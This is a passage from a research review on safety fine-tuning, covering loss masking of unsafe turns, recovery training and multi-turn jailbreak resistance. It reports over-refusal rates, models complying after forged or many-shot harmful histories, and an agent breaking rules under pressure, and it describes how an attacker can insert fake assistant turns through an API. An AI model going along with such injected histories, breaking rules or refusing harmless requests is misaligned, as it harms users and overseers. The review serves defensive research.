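Refusing is probably an easier skill than correcting a calculation, so this result may be less discouraging for safety fine-tuning than it looks. Correcting a mistake requires the model to find a different step that works, while refusing mostly requires it to notice that the text is harmful, which is closer to detecting a mistake. In the maths experiments, a very small update was enough for a model trained on perfect solutions to detect mistakes with 99% accuracy.

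### Faulty steps in agent training

Later work on agents has tested masking on real model errors. An agent is a model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Its log resembles a multi-turn dialogue, with a computer in the user's place. Successful logs often include failed assistant turns followed by turns that fix the problem, the same structure as a dialogue in which an unsafe reply precedes a refusal.

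*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained two Qwen3 models on about 18,000 logs of a larger model repairing software. A script looked for error messages from the terminal and masked the assistant turn that caused each one. It ignored errors from running tests or reproducing a bug, where a failure may be the intended result. The masked turns stayed in the context. The researchers trained with LLaMA Factory, whose default settings would have included them in the loss.

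The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

| Model | Order of training tasks | Errors unmasked | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Mixed | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | Easy tasks first | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| 32 billion parameters | Mixed | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | Easy tasks first | 50.4% | 52.6% |

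The gains are 10 to 15 problems out of 500. A single gain of that size could be due to chance, but all four comparisons show a gain. The script catches only errors that the terminal reports. A plausible edit to the wrong line produces no error message, so the models in both conditions still trained on many bad decisions.

In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model judge each step as a small agent attempted tasks. When the agent went wrong, the teacher explained the error and supplied a better action. The researchers added 708 successful logs with such corrections to a set of logs without errors, then trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on the mixture, with and without a mask on the wrong steps.

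The table gives the average reward, where 1 is complete success. The "unfamiliar" tests use tasks from outside the range of the training data.

| Test | No corrected logs | Corrected logs, errors unmasked | Corrected logs, errors masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.555 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks), familiar | 0.702 | 0.816 | 0.716 |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar | 0.667 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
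| SciWorld (science experiments), familiar | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.664 |
| SciWorld, unfamiliar | 0.541 | 0.576 | 0.660 |
| Reported average | 0.624 | 0.665 | 0.672 |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected logs, and the mask added less than 0.01 on average. The unmasked model solved about 14 more of the 140 familiar household tasks than the masked one. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can take wrong actions and still complete these tasks, so one that has learned some wrong actions explores more. Wrong actions may do more harm in the unfamiliar science tasks, where the mask helped most.

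In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of mask for agents that analyse satellite data. They argue that small models trained only on perfect logs handle tool failures badly, and that masking lets them see errors and recoveries without copying the errors. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 31.8% to 41.5% when it had to plan its own work. That gain comes from the entire fine-tuning stage, so it is weak evidence that the mask helps.

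Their reinforcement learning stage deals with a related problem. Standard methods give every turn in a successful log the same credit, including failed turns, which can train a model to make errors on purpose. Ouyang and colleagues therefore give zero credit to failed turns in above-average successful logs. Rewarding a whole safety conversation for ending in a refusal creates the same problem, because the reward would also reinforce an earlier unsafe reply.

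Task scores measure imitation only indirectly. An agent that repeats a bad command and then recovers can still get a full score, so a mask that prevents many bad commands may barely change the score. A model that complies with a harmful request cannot recover in this way, so the modest gains from masking in agent training are a poor guide to how much it would matter for unsafe turns.

### Toxic text and fictitious authors

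Toxicity is closer to this problem because researchers can measure how often a model produces the masked kind of text. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson et al., 2025) compares masking with ordinary training and with unlikelihood loss, which penalises unwanted tokens. The paper's approach is called SLUNG.

The researchers resumed the original training of OLMo 1B, a small open model, with 4 billion tokens left. They mixed about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents into the remaining data. Using a classifier's score for each sentence, they grouped 97 million of these tokens as non-toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 34 million as definitely toxic. The masked version applied no loss to the possibly and definitely toxic tokens but kept all the text as context.

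They then gave each model 2,000 openings to complete and scored the toxicity of the results. To test recognition, they trained a simple classifier on each model's hidden states and measured how well it separated toxic comments from harmless ones. Models trained with masking produced much less toxic output than ordinarily trained models and recognized toxicity better. Training on non-toxic Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the benefit came from having toxic text in the context.

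Masking didn't prevent imitation completely. In a smaller experiment that varied the toxic data from 20 million to 320 million tokens, the masked model's output became somewhat more toxic as the amount grew, though much less than with ordinary training. Some of this increase may come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed, and some from the remaining Reddit text, which shares the tone of the discussions around it. Masking unsafe turns could likewise allow some imitation if a developer overlooks an unsafe reply or leaves its cheerful opening in the loss.

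In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers to questions about fictitious authors, whose names the model could not have seen before, and masked or penalised the names. They wanted the model to learn the facts without writing the names, which stood in for copyrighted text that a model should understand but not reproduce.

| Training | Answers that include a name | Fully correct answers | At least partly correct answers |
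|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

Masking reduced the use of names nearly as much as the penalty did, with a similar drop in correct answers. This is surprising because the untrained model (first row) used a name in more than half of its answers, usually by copying it from the question. If the mask had only withheld training on names, the model might have kept using them.

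Instead, the masked model wrote "he" or "she", or left the author out, as in an answer that begins "Critics have praised". It may have learned to do this from the rest of the training text, since only the unmasked words counted in the loss. One training answer opens with "As a writer of the true crime genre" before it names the author, and another goes on to mention "Her books". If the model did learn from such wording, masking worked well because the remaining targets supplied alternatives to the names.

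The worked example has no such alternative, because masking leaves no training target after the bare harmful request. A model that complied with such requests before training may well keep complying unless the developer adds a plain refusal of the first request.

Toxic language and names are also easier to mask than compliance, because they appear in particular words or sentences. A response that complies with an unsafe request can include sentences that are harmless on their own.

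### What happens when the labels are wrong

Wang and colleagues found that harmless text mislabelled as toxic damages the model more when it is penalised than when it is masked. Masking the possibly toxic sentences caused no trouble, but penalising them slightly damaged the model, so they penalised only the definitely toxic ones.

Even then, the penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless text in the same style. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on non-toxic Reddit comments that were not in the training data. It was 17.14 for the masked model and 17.91 for the penalised one. A model trained on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences scored 17.19, so masking did not noticeably worsen predictions. For safety data, this supports masking borderline replies and penalising only clearly unsafe ones.

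The opposite error, failing to mask text that needs it, is more serious. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model by filtering medical words from its training data. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When they flipped some labels at random, a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further increases had a smaller effect.

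They could compensate by making the classifier flag more text. This removed nearly all the medical content along with some useful material, but larger models learned the useful material from what remained. A safety dataset developer can make the same choice and lose less, because masking a harmless reply removes only one training target.

### Why masking leaves some knowledge behind

Rathi and Radford also compared two ways of filtering. One masked the loss on medical tokens but left them visible to the model. The other replaced each medical token with a placeholder and masked the loss on the placeholder. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages.

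To test how much medical knowledge remained, they fine-tuned the finished models on medical papers until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal representations of a subject. The masked model needed three times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up. The placeholder model needed 13 times as many as the RMU model, or about four times as many as the masked model.

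The difference arises because masked text still influences training through gradients from later tokens, which pass through the hidden states computed over it. Suppose a web page describes a serious illness and then mentions that the family cancelled a holiday. If only the medical words are masked, the model is still trained to predict the cancellation. It does this better if its hidden states represent the illness as serious, so training builds some medical knowledge into them. If a placeholder replaces the medical words, the model has no description of the illness to represent and loses part of the context that makes the rest of the page coherent.

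The placeholder also helped with refusals. The researchers trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Compared with the unfiltered model, the placeholder model refused new health questions about twice as often, and the masked model refused them slightly less often. Neither filtered model refused noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model can easily separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't, and can use this difference to decide when to refuse.

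These results only partly transfer to unsafe turns. The models had to learn medical knowledge from the filtered data, but a chat model in safety fine-tuning has usually learned any harmful knowledge it has during pretraining, and no treatment of a few thousand dialogues will remove it. The developer wants to change whether the model uses that knowledge when asked. Harmful words are also familiar to such a model, so the developer can't expect the boost in refusals that came from unfamiliar medical terms.

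The mechanism still applies, because the refusal in the worked example trains the hidden states over the 200 masked tokens. This training favours whatever helps predict a refusal, such as recognising that the text is harmful. The toxicity experiments show that a mask can largely separate understanding a harmful reply better from being more willing to write one. The concern is greater when the tokens after the unsafe text build on it. For example, if the assistant's next turn helpfully discusses the masked instructions, that turn trains the model to use them.

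A developer could replace the unsafe reply in a safety dialogue with a placeholder, such as a short note that the text is missing. The user's question about "the second step" would then refer to nothing, as it does after careless rewriting. The model would also train on refusals that follow a note no real conversation contains.

### Masked unsafe text in safety training

The ablation by Yuan and colleagues is one of the closest tests of imitation in a safety setting. If LLaMA3-70B had learned to imitate the masked harmful text, it should have complied more often than after standard safety training. Instead, its average compliance across the six attacks fell from 70.6% to 47.3%. The two-point rises on CodeAttack and PAIR are too small to suggest much imitation. The comparison can't rule out a small effect, though, because the model was also trained to refuse after harmful text, which would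 hide it.

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared masking with rewriting in models that reason before they answer, in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They had noticed that such models often recognise a harmful request and then justify answering it, for instance by assuming that the user is a student. This pattern accounted for 93.7% of the unsafe answers they examined from DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers collected 15,000 harmful requests and had each model write its own reasoning. In one version of the training data, they rewrote the faulty part of the reasoning and trained on the whole result. In the other, they kept the faulty reasoning but masked its loss, added a passage in which the model checks itself, and trained on that passage and the safe answer. The table shows the average harmful compliance rate over five tests, in percent.

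| Model | Before training | Unsafe reasoning masked | Unsafe reasoning rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 |

The models still improved a lot when the unsafe reasoning stayed in the data, and for the two smaller models, keeping it made almost no difference. The largest model did better with rewriting. On one test of plain harmful requests, it complied with 14.8% after masking and 7.3% after rewriting.

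Imitation may explain that gap, but the lack of a training target explains it at least as well. Each model had written the faulty reasoning itself, so it was already likely to reason that way. Masking leaves this tendency unchanged and relies on the self-check to catch the problem, while rewriting trains the model to reason safely from that point. The same difference would arise in a dialogue where the model being trained wrote the unsafe turn. Each example is also a single reply, with no new user message between the unsafe text and the correction.

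Peng and colleagues used real multi-turn data in their comparison on Anthropic's dialogues. The comparison shows how much damage ordinary SFT on such data can do, but it can't isolate the effect of masking because their method also keeps the model close to its original predictions.

Developers can measure leakage in their own data. They can set aside some unsafe replies and compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives each one after its original request, before and after training on the masked dialogues. If the average rises, the model has become more likely to produce the unsafe replies despite the mask. The opening tokens need a separate check, because a small rise there can turn a refusal into compliance while barely changing the average over 200 tokens. Repeating the measurement on a copy trained with rewritten turns would show whether the masked text is responsible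 or whether fine-tuning in general has weakened the model's refusals.

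## Must a model train on harmful histories to resist them?

In most masking experiments, models learned little or none of the harmful text, so a developer can usually leave an unsafe turn in the history without much risk. But if clean dialogues teach a model to refuse just as well after an unsafe reply, the developer might as well rewrite every unsafe turn.

One side of this dispute expects training on clean dialogues to be insufficient. In clean data, every refusal follows a history in which the assistant behaved well, so the loss doesn't directly constrain what the model does after it has complied with a harmful request. Language models also tend to continue patterns, and in most text, someone who has explained the first step of a procedure goes on to explain the second. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (Zhou, Zare Zade and Zhu, 2026) makes a version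 of this argument about large reasoning models (LRMs). Published accounts suggest that the data used to train these models consists mostly of single prompts, so a history of unsafe replies is unfamiliar to them and can steer what they do next.

The other side expects a model trained to refuse harmful requests in general to keep refusing after an unsafe assistant turn. The user's goal is still visible after the assistant has gone along with it, so a model that recognises harmful goals should be able to refuse at the second turn as well as at the first. The linear classifier in *Any-Depth Alignment* detected harmful text from a model's hidden states almost perfectly, which suggests that the information needed to recognise harm is available to the model.

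### Safety over long conversations

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open-weight models refused less often late in a conversation than at the start, so the general disposition did not carry over perfectly. Each model talked to a second copy of itself, which played a user who pursued a fixed harmful goal throughout the conversation. The goal was to get either medical advice that should come from a professional or information about building a weapon. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

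The researchers counted depth in messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its 51st. Up to depth 11, they followed every branch of a tree in which each side wrote two alternative messages at each step. This gave 2,048 paths per tree, with ten trees for each model and goal. Beyond depth 11, the tree becomes too large to follow in full, so they ran 2,500 separate conversations for each model and goal.

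| Model and goal | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The decline began around depth 3 or 4 and was steepest early on. More attempts alone cannot explain it. If a model answers unsafely 10% of the time at every depth, more attempts make at least one unsafe answer more likely, but 90% of its replies at any given depth will still be safe. Here the share of safe replies fell as depth increased, so something in the accumulated conversation changed how the models replied.

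Two harmful goals are too few to estimate how common the problem is. The classifier may also rate a borderline reply as more harmful when the surrounding conversation is hostile. But the drop is large and appears in all six rows, so this classifier effect is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Earlier replies or a persistent user?

By its 51st reply, a model has usually given several unsafe answers and received about fifty messages from a user who keeps pushing. Only the unsafe answers bear on whether to train with unsafe turns in the history.

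Salmani and Lewis found that after roughly depth 30 to 40, the classifier labelled about half or more of the simulated user's messages safe, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the replies should have improved. This evidence is inconclusive because a mild follow-up can still pursue the harmful goal, and the earlier, more aggressive messages remain in the context. The researchers state that their design cannot separate the effect of earlier replies from the effects of repetition, conversation length or accumulated user messages.

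To isolate the effect of the assistant's earlier turns, an experimenter has to keep the user's turns fixed and change only what the assistant appears to have said. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests and eight models. Each request followed a forged history in which the assistant had either accepted or refused an earlier copy of it. The models complied in 81.0% of cases after an acceptance and 57.8% after a refusal. With no history, they complied in 75.3%.

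Earlier assistant turns therefore matter even when the user applies no extra pressure. Most of the gap comes from the refusals, which lowered compliance by 17.5 points relative to no history. The acceptances raised it by less than 6 points, and this effect varied across repeated tests. The topic mattered less than whether the assistant had refused or accepted. In a follow-up with 160 cases per condition, compliance was 41.9% after refusals, 67.5% after the assistant had accepted an unrelated task, and 76.9% after it had accepted the same task.

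These requests come from a public forum for security questions, and many of the people who make them have good reasons, so the results may understate or overstate how an unsafe history affects requests that a model should always refuse. Still, they support the second side of the dispute, because a refusal makes later refusals more likely. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) likewise found that models were less likely to comply with an unchanged final request when a refusal was inserted into the history.

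Pressure and earlier replies can also reinforce each other. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) gave the model Kimi a neutral follow-up after it had broken a rule, so that it had a chance to correct itself. Kimi did so in 62% of cases when it had broken the rule unprompted, but in only 20% when an employee had pressed it to cut costs. Red-teaming logs consist mostly of violations that a user worked to obtain. If Kimi's behaviour is typical, these are harder to recover from than violations that a developer wrote into the history.

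Training shouldn't make a model ignore all of its conversation history. *DailySafe* (2026) tested late-2026 models on conversations in which an earlier user message either left a danger in place or removed it, for example by giving a vehicle's height as 2.26 or 2.00 metres before the user drove into a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance. The assistant's earlier replies were identical in both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 supported the plan in 3.3% of trials when the danger was present and in 73.3% when it wasn't. A model needs this sensitivity to what users have told it, so training on harmful histories should only stop it from treating its own earlier compliance as a reason to comply again.

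### Training on dialogues full of harmful replies

Anil and colleagues (2024) showed that the more harmful exchanges precede a harmful question, the more likely a model is to answer it, and that fine-tuning only delayed this effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a better result from fine-tuning.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were dialogues in which the assistant answered harmful questions for 8 to 49 exchanges, or insulted the user for up to 65, before giving a safe or polite reply. Half of these dialogues used the model's real chat format for the harmful exchanges, and the other half put them in one long user message with imitation role labels. For the main results, the researchers computed the loss only on the final reply, masking the harmful turns. The remaining examples were ordinary conversations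 and a few number-sequence puzzles, intended to preserve the model's other abilities.

Two language models judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table shows their average verdicts, in percent, before and after training. The second and third sets of harmful questions came from sources that the researchers had not used for training.

| Test | No earlier exchanges | 4 harmful exchanges | 48 harmful exchanges |
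|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, training source | 93.5 → 97.0 | 94.5 → 97.0 | 55.0 → 98.0 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 99.0 → 99.5 | 93.5 → 100.0 | 71.0 → 99.0 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 98.5 → 99.5 | 97.0 → 92.5 | 78.5 → 96.0 (28 exchanges) |
| Insults | 98.0 → 97.5 | 58.0 → 98.0 | 3.5 → 98.5 |

Training nearly eliminated the effect of long harmful histories, and it worked on questions from unfamiliar sources. Histories of four exchanges had little effect even before training, except for insults. The drop in the third row could be due to chance. Most red-teaming dialogues have only a few unsafe turns, so for harmful questions they resemble the middle column more than the last one. The comparison is loose, though, because the exchanges tested here were unrelated to each other, whereas in a real dialogue each harmful request builds on the one before.

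The training did little harm to ordinary use. Over-refusal fell, and the model still learned a new task from examples in the prompt as well as before. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is not a significant change. The clearest loss was in long, harmless conversations. When the judges saw both models' replies side by side, they preferred the original's in 52% to 59% of cases and the trained model's in 18% to 23%. The trained model had drifted away from the explanatory, list-heavy style that Meta's training had given it. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that more varied ordinary conversations in the training data would reduce the drift.

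The researchers also tried computing the loss on some of the harmful replies. This made the model even less responsive to long harmful histories, and its other test results still looked good. But they dropped the idea as too dangerous, because the model might be learning the bad behaviour. Since the experiment put the harmful replies inside the user's message, it doesn't provide the missing comparison between masked and unmasked assistant turns.

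The main experiment also doesn't show that harmful histories are necessary, because it included no second model trained on the same safe replies without them. Zhou and colleagues ran that comparison on three reasoning models. The training data contained 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that models often refuse, all with good answers. In one version, each request stood alone. In the other, half of the requests followed four exchanges in which the assistant had reasoned badly and either complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. The answers that the model learned to give were the same in both versions.

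The researchers then tested the models on harmful requests that followed 16 harmful exchanges. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for SFT and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to the same request.

| Model | Before training | SFT, no histories | SFT, with histories | GRPO, no histories | GRPO, with histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
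| Llama-based, 8B | 36.8 | 10.0 | 78.5 | 86.0 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-based, 8B | 11.0 | 10.3 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2-based, 14B | 6.5 | 10.8 | 56.8 | 19.5 | 99.8 |

With SFT, models plainly do need to train on harmful histories to resist them. Models that had learned to refuse single requests almost always gave in after 16 harmful exchanges, and adding histories to half of the training examples greatly reduced how often this happened. On single requests from the training source, models trained with and without histories scored within two points of each other, so the improvement did not come from greater safety in general.

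The reinforcement learning results are less one-sided. For two of the three models, training on single requests alone carried over to the harmful histories most of the time. Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which may teach a more general habit than copying someone else's refusals. But the third model's 19.5% shows that developers can't count on the training to carry over.

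The test histories contained unsafe reasoning as well as unsafe replies, and researchers built them in the same way as the training histories. Many chat systems strip out earlier reasoning, so a model should be less likely to comply with harmful requests in an ordinary conversation. The experiment shows that a model trained with SFT needs training on this kind of history to resist it, but doesn't show that the same is true for a dialogue with one unsafe reply.

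### Learning from single requests

The best evidence that a model can do without multi-turn data comes from *TRACE*, whose own method uses the same 400 single-request pairs as its retests of DPO and DOOR. Averaged over seven multi-turn attacks, harmful compliance rates in percent were:

| Model | Before training | SFT on the safe replies | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 26.6 |
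| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 27.3 |

SFT on the same safe replies barely helped, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues. So the improvement must come from how the method uses its data.

On the safe reply, the method gives more weight to tokens that lead into a refusal. It compares the original model with a copy from which other researchers have removed the tendency to refuse. The difference between the two models' log-probabilities for token $j$ is $r_j$, which is large for tokens typical of refusals. Each token also gets credit for what follows it:

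$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

For example, suppose the tokens in the refusal "I cannot help" have made-up $r_j$ values of 0.2, 3.0 and 0.5. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the setting that worked best, $G$ is about 1.8 for "I", 3.25 for "cannot" and 0.5 for "help". "I" has the smallest $r_j$ but a higher $G$ than "help" because it leads to "cannot", and half of that token's $G$ is added to its own value. After rescaling, the $G$ values become the token weights in the loss.

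The method selects up to ten positions in the harmful reply where the model's preference for the recorded token has risen most, or fallen least, since training began. At each position, it penalises that token and the model's own most likely alternatives. Penalising the alternatives addresses the weakness of unlikelihood loss, which can push a model from "Sure" to "Certainly". A third term penalises large gradients to limit how far the model drifts from its original abilities.

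Removing the weighting on the safe reply raised Llama's average compliance from 27.1% to 50.4%. Removing the penalty on the harmful reply raised it only to 34.9%, so most of the benefit comes from teaching the refusal more effectively.

The link from single requests to dialogues rests on an assumption about intent. Let $c$ be a point in a dialogue where the model might write something unsafe, and $\bar c$ a point in a harmful training reply whose request has the same harmful intent. $Q(c)$ is the total probability the model gives to unsafe next tokens at $c$. The assumption is that moving between the dialogue and its training counterpart raises this probability by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, both for the trained model going from $\bar c$ to $c$ and for the original model going from $c$ to $\bar c$. If training has cut the unsafe probability at $\bar c$ by a factor of $e^{\Delta}$,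 then:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(c) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} Q_{\text{new}}(\bar c) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{base}}(\bar c) \;\le\; e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta} Q_{\text{base}}(c)$$

Suppose training makes unsafe tokens 20 times less likely after the single request. If the dialogue changes their probability by at most a factor of 2, both before and after training, then training makes them at least 20 / (2 × 2) = 5 times less likely in the dialogue. If the dialogue can change their probability by a factor of 5, a reduction is no longer guaranteed, because 5 × 5 exceeds 20.

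A full conversation also contains points with no counterpart in training. The paper's bound on the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation, $\mathcal{R}$, allows for them:

$$\mathcal{R} \;\le\; \big[\,1 - \rho\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\,\big]\,\mathcal{B} + L$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the unsafe probability that the original model would give, summed over the conversations the trained model gets into. $\rho$ is the share of $\mathcal{B}$ at points with a counterpart, and $L$ is any increase elsewhere. With $\rho$ at 0.8 and a fivefold reduction, the bracket is 0.36, so the bound is 36% of $\mathcal{B}$ plus $L$. Because $\mathcal{B}$ uses the trained model's conversations, the bound does not guarantee that risk falls by 64% from its level before training.

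The two sides in effect disagree about the size of $\varepsilon$. If earlier compliance hardly changes how a model reads a harmful request, $\varepsilon$ is small and training on single requests is enough. Forged acceptances had a modest effect in the cybersecurity tests, which suggests that $\varepsilon$ is small for short histories. But the collapse of the SFT models after 16 exchanges suggests that it is much larger for long histories with unsafe reasoning.

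*TRACE*'s results do not show that clean data is enough. The method penalises harmful tokens deep inside a harmful reply, so the model does train with harmful text in its context, as it does with DOOR or when refusals are trained after harmful prefixes. The tests also count an attack as successful if any reply in the conversation is unsafe, so a model can pass by refusing early, without ever facing an unsafe turn of its own. The low attack success rates are good evidence that training on single requests can prevent the first unsafe reply, but little evidence about recovery after one.

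Prevention matters a great deal, though, because small failure rates add up over a conversation. A model with a 5% chance of an unsafe reply at each turn has a 40% chance of at least one in ten turns. Even with the new method, the X-Teaming attack succeeded against Qwen-3.5-9B in 76.7% of cases, so many conversations will still reach a point where only recovery can help. The method also raised Llama's refusal rate on safe but alarming-sounding prompts from 5.5% to 17.2%. A milder setting lowered this to 12.2%, with average multi-turn compliance at 31.3%.

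Well-chosen training on single requests can therefore substantially reduce successful multi-turn attacks. Developers who expect the model to receive histories that already contain unsafe replies have good reason to include some in training, especially when using SFT.

### The model's own unsafe text or someone else's

Harmful histories for training can come from the model being trained or from another source. Most of the recovery methods described so far use histories from another source, so the mistakes in them may not resemble the ones the model itself makes.

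*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collects a reasoning model's own mistakes during reinforcement learning. A guardrail model checks the reasoning as the model writes it. When it flags two tokens in a row as unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe point and stores what came before. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe, or helpful when the request was harmless. New entries replace old ones, so the collection keeps up with the model's changing mistakes.

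The natural comparison is RECAP, Peng and colleagues' method, which inserts fixed unsafe reasoning from another model. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers on four sets of jailbreak prompts. All three methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, but the first inserted no unsafe reasoning.

| Model | Before training | No unsafe reasoning | Borrowed (RECAP) | Own (Self-ReSET) |
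|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 91.9 |

The model's own text did better in every case. Fixed text from elsewhere helped the first two models moderately and did not help Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such text helps less as models become better at reasoning, because it differs more from the reasoning they would generate themselves. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only three models.

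The advantage was larger for unsafe reasoning that was hard to recognise because the harmful purpose emerged gradually from harmless-looking steps. On a test of such reasoning, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers 23.5% and 37% of the time after Self-ReSET, which trains models on their own mistakes, and 2% and 10.5% of the time after RECAP, so even the better method failed in most cases. Recovery stayed stable when the models started from unsafe reasoning of different lengths, but that reasoning was the models' own, which favours a method that trains on such text. Self-ReSET did not noticeably reduce accuracy in mathematics. Models trained with it answered 96% to 98% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test, slightly more than those trained with RECAP.

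The two methods differ in more than who wrote the unsafe text. Self-ReSET also cuts the text where the danger starts, refreshes it throughout training and gives it priority over ordinary prompts. A fair test of authorship would apply the same procedure to another model's mistakes. The comparison also covers only recovery within one stretch of reasoning, so it doesn't show how well models recover after a completed unsafe turn.

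The collection also depends on the model's mistakes, so fewer unsafe passages reach the buffer as training succeeds. If a model already refuses nearly everything, its developer may have to use stronger red-teaming to collect enough examples, or borrow them after all.

### Why a model can't assume it wrote its history

A model's context can include assistant turns that the model didn't write, so training on its own mistakes may not cover every history it could meet. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers, explains that the standard interface keeps no record of the conversation, so the developer's program sends the full history with every request. Developers can write the earlier assistant turns themselves instead of using Claude's. This has harmless uses, such as showing the model the style an application wants or continuing a conversation that began with a different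 model. But an attacker with the same access can insert a reply in which the assistant agreed to a harmful request.

Models can only sometimes tell when assistant text in their context isn't their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and then inserted text in which the assistant took the opposite view. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified the inserted text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how the researchers inserted it, and never disowned its own text. More detailed questions raised its detection rate considerably. In a separate test with ordinary multi-turn conversations, 14 models almost never mentioned a replaced turn unless asked. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes did so unprompted.

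A model can resist text it didn't write without recognising it as foreign. When a complete earlier turn was inserted, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without identifying the turn as foreign in 28% of cases. It identified the turn but went along with it in only 4%. Across models, the ability to recognise inserted text was almost unrelated to the ability to resist it. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while a clash with its own preferences mainly affected whether it resisted.

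If all the harmful turns in a dataset come from one other model, the model being trained could learn to recognize their unfamiliar style and refuse on that basis. It would then do well on similar logs but badly after its own unsafe replies. If all the harmful turns are its own, it gets no practice with histories written by others. No study has yet compared these mixtures on multi-turn safety dialogues, but a developer can guard against both problems by including unsafe turns from the model itself and from several other sources, and by testing recovery separately on each.

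## How recovery training affects first replies and harmless follow-ups

Training a model to recover from unsafe turns could make its replies worse at other points in a conversation. In the worked example, last-turn loss trains the model to refuse after it has given harmful help, but doesn't train its reply to the original request. The model might learn to comply first and refuse afterwards. It might also learn to refuse whenever the history contains harmful text, even if the user has moved on to asking for help with a cover letter.

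Training on more refusals of opening requests should reduce late refusal, but it may also make the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Late refusal

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models that can start an unsafe reply, produce a special reset marker and begin again with a safe reply. Developers worry that a model might learn to start unsafely and then correct itself by accident. In this design, the serving software deletes everything up to the marker, so the user sees only the second attempt.

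For a request $x$, a safe reply $y^+$, the first $k$ tokens of an unsafe reply $y^-$ and the reset marker $z$, the SFT loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(z, y^+ \mid x, y^-_{\le k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

The first term is a recovery example with the unsafe draft masked. The second term trains the model to give the safe reply directly after the request, which the worked example does not do. To choose $k$, the researchers tried random cut-off points until a safety classifier judged the draft unsafe.

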